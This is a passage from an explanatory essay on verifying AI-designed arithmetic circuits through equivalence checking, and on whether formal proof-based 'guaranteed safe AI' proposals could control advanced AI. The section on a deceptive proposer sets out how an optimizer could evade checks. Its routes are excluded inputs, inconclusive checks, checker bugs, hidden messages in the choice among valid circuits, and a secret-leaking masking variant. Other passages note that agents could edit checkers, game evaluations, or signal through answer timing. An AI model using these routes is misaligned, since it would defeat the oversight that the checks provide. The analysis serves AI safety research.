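| RL-MUL 2.0 | reinforcement learning agent | a trusted multiplier | a proof by ABC, on the source code | the netlist after synthesis |
| Circuit Transformer | neural network | a truth table | the search space: a filter blocks wrong gates | the filter's code |
| CircuitEvo | language model | a truth table | a correction step, then every input | the table itself |
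| ABC-RL | tree search with a neural network | the starting circuit | sound steps | a bug in one of ABC's steps |
| Evolved ABC | language-model agents | each benchmark's original circuit | a proof by ABC on every benchmark | a faulty rule that no benchmark triggers, or an altered checker |
| ROVER | rewrite rules | the original source code | a proof by a commercial checker | a bug in that checker |
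| AlphaEvolve, TPU circuit | language model | the original source code | unpublished | unknown |
| EvolVE | language model | an English description | tests | any input the tests omit, or a wrong test |

ABC's checker works the same way on an adder from a language model as on a multiplier from a reinforcement learning agent, and using it doesn't require knowing how good either program is at arithmetic.

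### Whether checking is easier than finding

The usual explanation for this success is that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of a product of two 1,000-digit primes, where recovering the primes is practically impossible but checking them takes a split second. Cook suggests that an unreliable AI is acceptable where the gap is that wide. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei also notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it.

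One multiplication confirms a proposed factorization, but no similarly short calculation is known to confirm that two large circuits are equal, because they must agree on every input. The problem is coNP-complete. A single counterexample proves that two circuits differ, but no short proof is known to exist for every pair that is equal. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation. In his example, a language model points out possible bugs in a large program, and a person can judge whether a reported bug is real much more easily than find it unaided. A counterexample helps a chip designer in the same way, but neither a counterexample nor a bug report helps to establish that no bug remains.

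Producing a correct circuit can be easier than checking one. A program can copy the reference, or apply a thousand valid identities to it at random, and the result is correct without any search. Someone who receives only the result may be unable to prove that it is correct. Arisca, for example, could not verify 88 multipliers that a standard ABC script had restructured correctly.

In the worst case, finding the smallest circuit is at least as hard as checking whether two circuits are equivalent. A program that could always find the smallest circuit could also do the check, because the smallest equivalent of a miter is the constant 0 exactly when its two circuits are equivalent. This supports the usual explanation, but it gives only a lower bound on the difficulty of the search and does not make the check any easier. None of the systems in the table needs the smallest circuit, because they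 only look for a better one.

The check is feasible because the circuit has few inputs or because the two circuits are related. With few inputs, a computer can try every combination, however the circuit was produced. For larger circuits, *Equivalence Checking and Simulation By Computing Range Reduction* (2015) divides existing methods into those that ignore the similarity of the two circuits, which scale badly with size, and those that exploit it, which handle quite large circuits but become less effective as the circuits become less alike.

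*Equivalence Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2015) suggests a way to describe this similarity. Two circuits are similar if, for each signal in one, a small set of signals in the other determines its value. The smaller these sets, the more similar the circuits. In the two carry circuits, a XOR b has no equivalent signal in the OR version, but a OR b and ab together determine it, since a XOR b is 1 exactly when a OR b is 1 and ab is 0. Two signals are enough for every gate in the reference. An optimizer that works by local replacements tends to keep such sets small, which is why a checker can usually verify its changes.

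The same paper argues that better equivalence checking allows more powerful synthesis transformations and so better circuits. Conversely, if the checker reaches no verdict on an aggressively optimized multiplier, the designer has to use a larger one, so the checker limits which of the proposer's circuits are usable.

Researchers disagree about how much of equivalence checking remains unsolved. In 2006, Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* that, "contrary to common belief", it was not a solved problem, because existing methods kept failing on new applications and larger circuits. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) remarks in passing that SAT sweeping and computer algebra have made it a settled engineering task. The remark fits ordinary logic but not the 88 multipliers on which Arisca failed. The difficulty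 also depends heavily on the form of the problem. In the 2006 paper, one industrial miter went unsolved for hours until a single quick pass of logic rewriting solved it.

### What else has to be in place

Even a fast check needs a reference to compare against. Addition has a complete definition, and an old circuit fixes an output for every input, even if its designers wanted a different one. An English description leaves some cases undefined. In an example from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a paper on the hardware language VHDL, one language model wrote both a circuit and its test. The circuit failed the test because the model had miscalculated an expected value, a 64-bit constant in which only the top 20 bits should have been 1. After the model corrected the constant, the unchanged circuit passed all 132 samples. This was a false alarm, but a model that misread the task could make the same mistake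 in both files, and then a wrong circuit would pass.

Even with a formal specification, someone has to decide which document to treat as the specification when a task's description and its test conflict. The method in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) guarantees that every design satisfies a formal contract derived from the task. On benchmark problems whose description contradicts the official test, none of its designs passed that test. An unaided language model passed more of these defective problems, but with no guarantee that its designs met the stated requirements.

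The function also has to be finite and independent of its surroundings. An adder's output depends only on its current inputs, so a theorem about all input pairs covers its whole function. A circuit with registers may behave correctly for a million clock cycles and then change. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) demonstrates this with an encryption circuit containing a hardware Trojan, a malicious change hidden in a design. A commercial tool that examines a limited number of cycles found the original Trojan easily. The tool misses a Trojan that triggers after the last examined cycle, and the modification used in the demonstration added only 0.4% to the area. An inductive invariant covers all cycles, but a checker has to find one. Outside hardware there may be no finite statement to prove. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which is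 quick to propose but takes years to test on people.

The result of the equivalence check must not depend on area or delay. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, including a continuous reward that ranks many solutions. He notes that most benchmarks lack this reward because an answer is either right or wrong, and that developers can compensate by averaging over many examples. Area and delay provide a ranking for circuits, so designers do not need to give partial credit to a circuit that is right on most inputs. When CircuitEvo scored circuits only by size, it favoured wrong ones. In the 2020 contest, which scored accuracy, even the best entries were wrong on many inputs.

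Rejecting a proposal does little harm in these cases because the designer can use the reference instead. Even if the checker rejects or times out on most proposals, the chip is no worse than before. A team that designs a circuit from an English description has no reference to fall back on. The check also has to come early because, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), measuring quality can take days or weeks in some chip design tasks.

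Correcting a fault after manufacture costs far more, because the chip has to be made again, which engineers call a respin. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* summarizes a 2022 survey in which only 24% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, with 604 participants, reports that the share is still falling. These figures cover every kind of fault in whole chips, so they show what late discovery costs the industry but reveal little about optimized arithmetic.

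Finally, the proposer must not be able to change the checker. Yu and Ren's agents may have been able to edit ABC's miter code. A weaker form of the same problem arises when the proposer can see the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* warns that the agent in its HORIZON system, which can inspect the output of every evaluation, may learn to satisfy the evaluation without solving the task. The paper recommends giving agents diagnostic feedback during repair and keeping the final scoring separate.

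Tests don't need to be hidden from the optimizer if they cover every input. T-Net, for example, trains on the same truth table that is later used to check its circuits, and any circuit that matches every row is correct. Tests that cover only some inputs have to be hidden, because a circuit can pass them all and still be wrong.

### What equivalence leaves out

A circuit that passes an equivalence check shares any fault in its reference. *GateTruth* (2026) audited the tests in RTLLM, a public set of hardware design problems, by planting small faults in the reference designs and counting how many the tests detected. The tests detected every planted fault in only 13 of 46 designs, and they were weakest for the larger designs. The reference for one further design, a divider, failed its own test even without a planted fault. In the set that Hsin and colleagues corrected, faulty references had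 often caused correct designs to be penalized.

Faults of this kind are common in industry. Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA, reports from the 2022 survey that design errors are the leading cause of functional flaws, and that engineers often complain about changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Most such errors are probably already in the source code when synthesis begins, so comparing the netlist with that code would not reveal them. Adders and multipliers largely avoid this problem because their definitions are short and everyone agrees on them.

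The check also ignores gate delay and power use. SemiWiki ranks the causes of respins as logic, analog behaviour, power, clocking and yield, and equivalence checking addresses only logic. Of two equivalent circuits, one can be too slow or use twice as much power as the other. Roy and colleagues left power out of PrefixRL's objective because simulating it takes too much computing. They also assumed that all inputs arrive at the same time, but in a multiplier's final adder, the inputs from the middle columns of the compressor tree arrive last. Each of these circuits therefore needs separate timing and power analysis, which conventional chip design already includes.

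Secret data can leak through power consumption as well. An attacker who measures a chip's power while it encrypts may be able to infer the key. Designers counter this with masking, which combines each secret bit with random bits so that no single wire carries the secret. Suppose a chip holds a secret bit k as u = k XOR r, where r is random, and needs to replace r with a fresh random bit m. It can compute

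(u XOR m) XOR r or (u XOR r) XOR m.

Both versions compute k XOR m for every input, using two XOR gates. The first gate in the second version outputs k, but no wire in the first version carries it. An equivalence checker correctly accepts either version in place of the other. A synthesis tool set to use a late-arriving m as late as possible would choose the second.

*PoSyn* (2025) warns that synthesis tools may also delete protective logic because it looks redundant, and proposes choosing library cells to obscure the power pattern. *ASCENT* (2024) uses learning and Monte Carlo tree search to find synthesis recipes that leak less information. It works with open-source tools because commercial ones offer no direct way to optimize for leakage. Both rely on the fact that netlists with the same function can leak different amounts of information.

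The reported gains in area and delay are not proven either. In *ARES* (2026), agents rewrite hardware source code, and a formal tool compares the result with the original because the 10,000 random test inputs cannot exercise every structure. *ARES* measures area with a commercial synthesis tool because gains measured with a weaker one would include changes that a commercial tool makes anyway. In *CktEvo* (2026), rewrites that had helped with open-source tools gained much less under a commercial tool, which often reduced the old and new code to the same netlist. One design still shrank by 537 µm² under the commercial tool.

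An optimizer can exploit a figure like this without intending to cheat, as PrefixRL's agents did when they optimized the simple delay formula. The remedy is to repeat the measurement with tools that the optimizer never used, as Roy and colleagues did. Even then, the result is only a measurement, and it could change with a different manufacturing process or on a busier chip.

### A proposer that tries to deceive

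The systems in the table produce wrong circuits by accident, or because a wrong circuit scores well. A proposer trying to deceive would put its fault where tests are unlikely to find it, for example on a single input pair of a 64-bit adder. An exhaustive check or a sound proof still could not pass the faulty circuit, because the verdict depends only on the circuit and the reference. *TroLL* (2023) also names equivalence checking as a way to tell whether a netlist contains a Trojan.

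The proposer could even supply the proof, since a verified checker rejects an invalid proof whether the error is deliberate or accidental. The designer still has to trust the translation into clauses. An unverified checker is a weaker defence, because a deceptive optimizer that knew of a bug in it could exploit the bug deliberately, while an ordinary one would hit it only by chance or through long search.

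Such a proposer can exploit any input that the check excludes. Design D, the multiplier whose operands must never be −8, is correct on 225 input pairs, and its check leaves out the other 31. A proposer could make the circuit do anything on those 31 pairs and still pass, so the designer depends entirely on the rest of the chip to keep −8 from reaching the multiplier. A designer should therefore exclude as few inputs as possible and specify an output for every other input, even an arbitrary one.

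A deceptive proposer could also exploit an inconclusive check by restructuring a multiplier until no checker finished, so that an impatient designer might accept it after a few million successful tests. WolFEx would be vulnerable to this because it counts a timeout as success. If the designer treats "unknown" as a rejection, the proposer can only waste some computing time.

It is harder to stop a proposer from exploiting the choice among correct circuits. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* notes that even if an AI's answers reach people only after passing a check, the AI can still influence them through its choice among valid solutions. With three inputs and four AND gates, an average of 5,400 netlists compute each function, enough to carry a hidden message of about 12 bits, and larger circuits can carry far more. The designer can erase most of the message by running the netlist through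 their own synthesis tool. A more practical danger is a deliberate leak in a circuit that computes the right function. If a proposer replaced the first masking formula with the second, the circuit would pass every equivalence check but put the secret bit on a wire.

The check also cannot cover changes made after it has run. *TroLL* points out that when a foundry inserts a Trojan, the designer has no netlist of the altered chip to compare. Recovering one requires dissecting the chip and reconstructing its gates from images. As of 2023, no one had publicly done this for a whole chip made on a process more advanced than 14 nanometres, while the newest chips used 3-nanometre processes.

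## Whether the same arrangement could be used for general AI

Some AI safety researchers want to place a formal check between powerful AI systems and the world, much as chip designers place an equivalence check between an optimizer and a chip. The AI could be opaque or even hostile, because nothing it produced would take effect without a proof. Sceptics reply that most of what people want from AI has no equivalent of a reference circuit to check the output against.

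### The proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the best tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem, and simple, reliable hardware can check a proof with little computation. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in his 1998 thesis. This is software that comes with a machine-readable proof that it will meet a given specification when run. Graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would contain hardware that works only when given a valid proof.

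People would write the specifications with help from AI, while AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each stop working unless someone supplied a proof of safety.

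Both men, with 15 others, also wrote a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components together. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

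Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover ordinary testing and automated searches for failures. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero also qualifies. Level 10 also requires that people can read the proof. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

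The table sets the adders of earlier sections beside three of the paper's examples.

| Task | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Making a smaller adder | none, beyond the logic of each gate | same output as the reference for every input |
| Translating a program from C to Rust | limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do | same behaviour as the original, and no security flaws of listed types |
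| Driving a car | the car's other parts, the people and objects nearby, the weather | a ranked set of driving rules |
| Screening DNA orders | how molecular structure relates to disease | reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, accept those useful to health |

Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, while safety usually depends on what happens afterwards. For an adder, the relation between inputs and outputs is the whole specification. Code translation comes closest to the adder, since the original program serves as the reference. DNA screening has no such reference, and its world model would have to include a large part of biology.

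### What the proposals take from hardware

Dalrymple and colleagues do not use machine-designed circuits as evidence, although NVIDIA had reported its learned adders two years earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro cite chips as a precedent, noting that by 2000 engineers routinely checked chip designs with SAT solvers and related tools. Otherwise, the papers mostly discuss hardware as something to protect. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs for sensors, memory and processors that extend to the underlying physics, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. In the Rowhammer attack, repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows, which no proof about the software rules out.

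Omohundro has since argued more directly from chips, in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He points out that semiconductor engineers use design rules that strongly guarantee how a chip will behave, even though the physics is complicated. The industry survey of respins partly supports him, since logic errors ranked above faults in analog behaviour and power. The simplified physical model therefore seems more reliable than the designs that engineers build on it. The same ranking also counts against specifications, because some of the logic errors originate in them.

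The circuit results bear most directly on the claim that a proof makes the proposer's motives irrelevant. Verified proof checkers and ReVEAL both keep the verdict independent of the proposer. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, separates the two in the same way in her reply to critics. She largely agrees that nobody can prove much about a large model's weights, but says the guarantees are not about the weights.

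Omohundro also claims that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This claim fits circuits poorly. Arisca's 88 unproved multipliers were all correct, though ABC had derived them from correct ones. Omohundro's proposal to design systems so that people can verify them has better support. For example, keeping an unoptimized netlist can turn a very hard multiplier proof into a quick one.

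### The case against

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length. Dickson mainly objects that a proof holds only for the model, and any model of the physical world is simplified, approximate and uncertain. He compares the proposals with the formal verification of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered the program's internal logic, but not the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor.

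Dickson's other objections concern the work needed besides the proof itself. He argues that predicting events in the world requires accurate data on its starting state, which nobody has for most threats. AI is getting better at finding proofs, but modelling and specification come first and are harder, so AI that could do them might arrive too late to help. Users also cannot easily check that a physical machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests that cryptographic methods could tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that people would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The difficulty of reconstructing a finished chip gives this last objection some support.

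*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes an older and stronger claim, that nobody could prove a safe system safe even after building one. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible and warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. *On Controllability of AI* also quotes an intuition that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Size alone does not make proof impossible, because programs have proved 128-bit multipliers correct. However, those proofs depend on a regular structure of adders, and a city or a human body has no structure that regular.

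Zac Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop that drafted the 2024 paper and turned down an offer of co-authorship. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the DNA proposals need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers do not know what roughly 40% of human RNA does. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he calls the agenda "vaporware" and complains that its advocates restrict it to well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, but speak of near-future AI in general when they explain why it matters. Another commenter thought "vaporware" was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and test projects were already under way.

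### Whether an approximate model is enough

The dispute is partly about what the advocates promise. Dickson says they guarantee zero failures. Martinez Suñe replies that the 2024 paper allows specifications to include probabilities of harm, so it does not depend on a 0% failure rate. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of ensuring that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

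Ammann addresses the problem of imperfect models with sound overapproximation. A model need not predict a machine's exact temperature if it gives a correct upper bound, such as 50 degrees. This model leaves many questions open but implies nothing false, so a proof based on it still holds in reality.

SAT sweeping already works this way when it compares signals over a cut. It allows for combinations of cut values that never occur in the circuit, so it can reject a correct match but never accept a wrong one.

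Ammann's proposal for viruses has the same structure. A program would compare every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a human body, and look for any pair that could let the virus in. If there is none, the virus cannot infect people. She accepts that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies. It would not cover toxins, which the DNA example in the 2024 paper includes. A difference from circuits also favours the sceptics. A checker that fails on one cut can go back towards the inputs, where the description is exact, but a biologist who finds the protein model too coarse has no exact description to use instead.

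Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as plans get longer, so long plans need extremely accurate models. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that a plan meets its specification for n steps according to the model, the plan should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand.

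Ammann's remedy is to verify only a short stretch at a time. In one design, an advanced AI controls a system, with a simple, trusted controller as backup. Before each move, a program checks whether the trusted controller could still return the system to safety if the AI continued for two more steps. If not, the trusted controller takes over. A circuit designer can similarly fall back on the reference circuit at any time before manufacture, but a fast-moving car may have no safe state it can reach.

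Both papers assume there will be adversaries, which limits how much a probabilistic guarantee can establish. A guarantee of fewer than one error in a million random additions would hold for the 256-bit adder that ignores all but its top 20 columns, yet an attacker who knew the design could make it fail every time. The probability depends on an assumption about who chooses the inputs, which is part of the world model. Exact circuit proofs cover every input and so avoid this problem, but for the same reason they offer no evidence that weaker guarantees would withstand an intelligent opponent.

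Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it runs and switch it off if events contradicted the world model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe AI", but a weaker one of the design, because the monitor checks the world model, which the proof assumes is correct.

### Whether specifications can be written in parts

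Dalrymple and colleagues agree with their critics that "harm" is vague and that formalizing it for a chatbot would take a very detailed world model. They also warn that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimizes against it. Such substitutes have done limited damage in circuit design because they stood in only for area and delay, as with PrefixRL's simple delay formula. In an open-ended task, the specification itself would be an approximation.

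The advocates respond that work can start with parts that people can specify. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They point out that engineers can sometimes specify a whole system when they cannot specify its components. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a correctly recognised pedestrian, but a rule against hitting people is easier to write down.

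Omohundro treats DNA synthesis this way. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. The list serves as the reference circuit, and checking a sequence against it is trivial. Deciding which sequences are safe is still a hard biological question, but people rather than a program would answer it in advance, and a useful new sequence would have to wait for the board's approval.

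Ammann expects breadth to come from using one general procedure to produce many narrow applications. ROVER and RTLREX show that circuit proofs divide well, but both had a specification of the whole circuit before the proof was divided. They therefore do not show that a collection of partial specifications is enough for safety. As with the masked circuit in the previous section, a property that nobody has listed is not protected, however good the proofs of the others are.

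Another partial specification would limit what an AI can communicate through its choice of answer. Ammann proposes that the AI prove its solution is the only correct one, so that it can convey at most one bit, by answering or declining. Circuit optimization cannot meet this condition, because many different circuits would satisfy a designer who wants a smaller adder. As a fallback, she proposes putting an upper bound on the information that the choice can carry. One commenter adds that an AI could also send a message through the time it takes to give each answer.

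### How much work can be checked

Omohundro maintains that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work has solutions that a program can prove correct and unique, but nobody in the discussion gave one. Hatfield-Dodds expects that developers who limited themselves to verified tools would lose out to those building generally capable AI.

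Machine-designed arithmetic circuits are used in commercial chips, so checkable work can be valuable, but their success is weak evidence about how much other work can be checked. Even within chip design, a circuit written from an English description may have no reference to check against. Ammann cites a one-year rise in scores from 26% to 63% on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, as a sign that AI will make verification easy. Better provers would help with multipliers, but Dickson objects that proving is not the bottleneck in open domains.

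Several participants take a position between the two camps. Hatfield-Dodds says he is broadly a fan of using AI to write formally verified software, but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. Ammann thinks the approach suits fields with solid scientific foundations, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not consider it promising for chatbots. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that verified sensors, remote kill switches and security software may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not. These participants disagree mainly about how much such limited successes would reduce the danger from advanced AI. Ammann argues that securing software and infrastructure would remove many of the ways a hostile AI or person could do damage. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be great but does not count it as an AI safety agenda.

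The plans for the largest test of the fuller idea, a programme called Safeguarded AI, have changed. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up the programme under David Dalrymple. ARIA described its aim as a "gatekeeper" AI that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning work, and to try the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA (2025) invited proposals by 1 October 2025 for that work, which was to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

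Late in 2025 ARIA turned away from this plan. According to a later ARIA update, it chose to expand the programme's work on tools for writing formal models and specifications and for checking proofs, and then to shift the main focus of the applications towards cybersecurity. Ammann is now programme director and has written a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The change came before the machine learning phase was due to begin, so it is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper would have worked. It also moves the programme towards software, where proofs are about a formal text, as they are for netlists.
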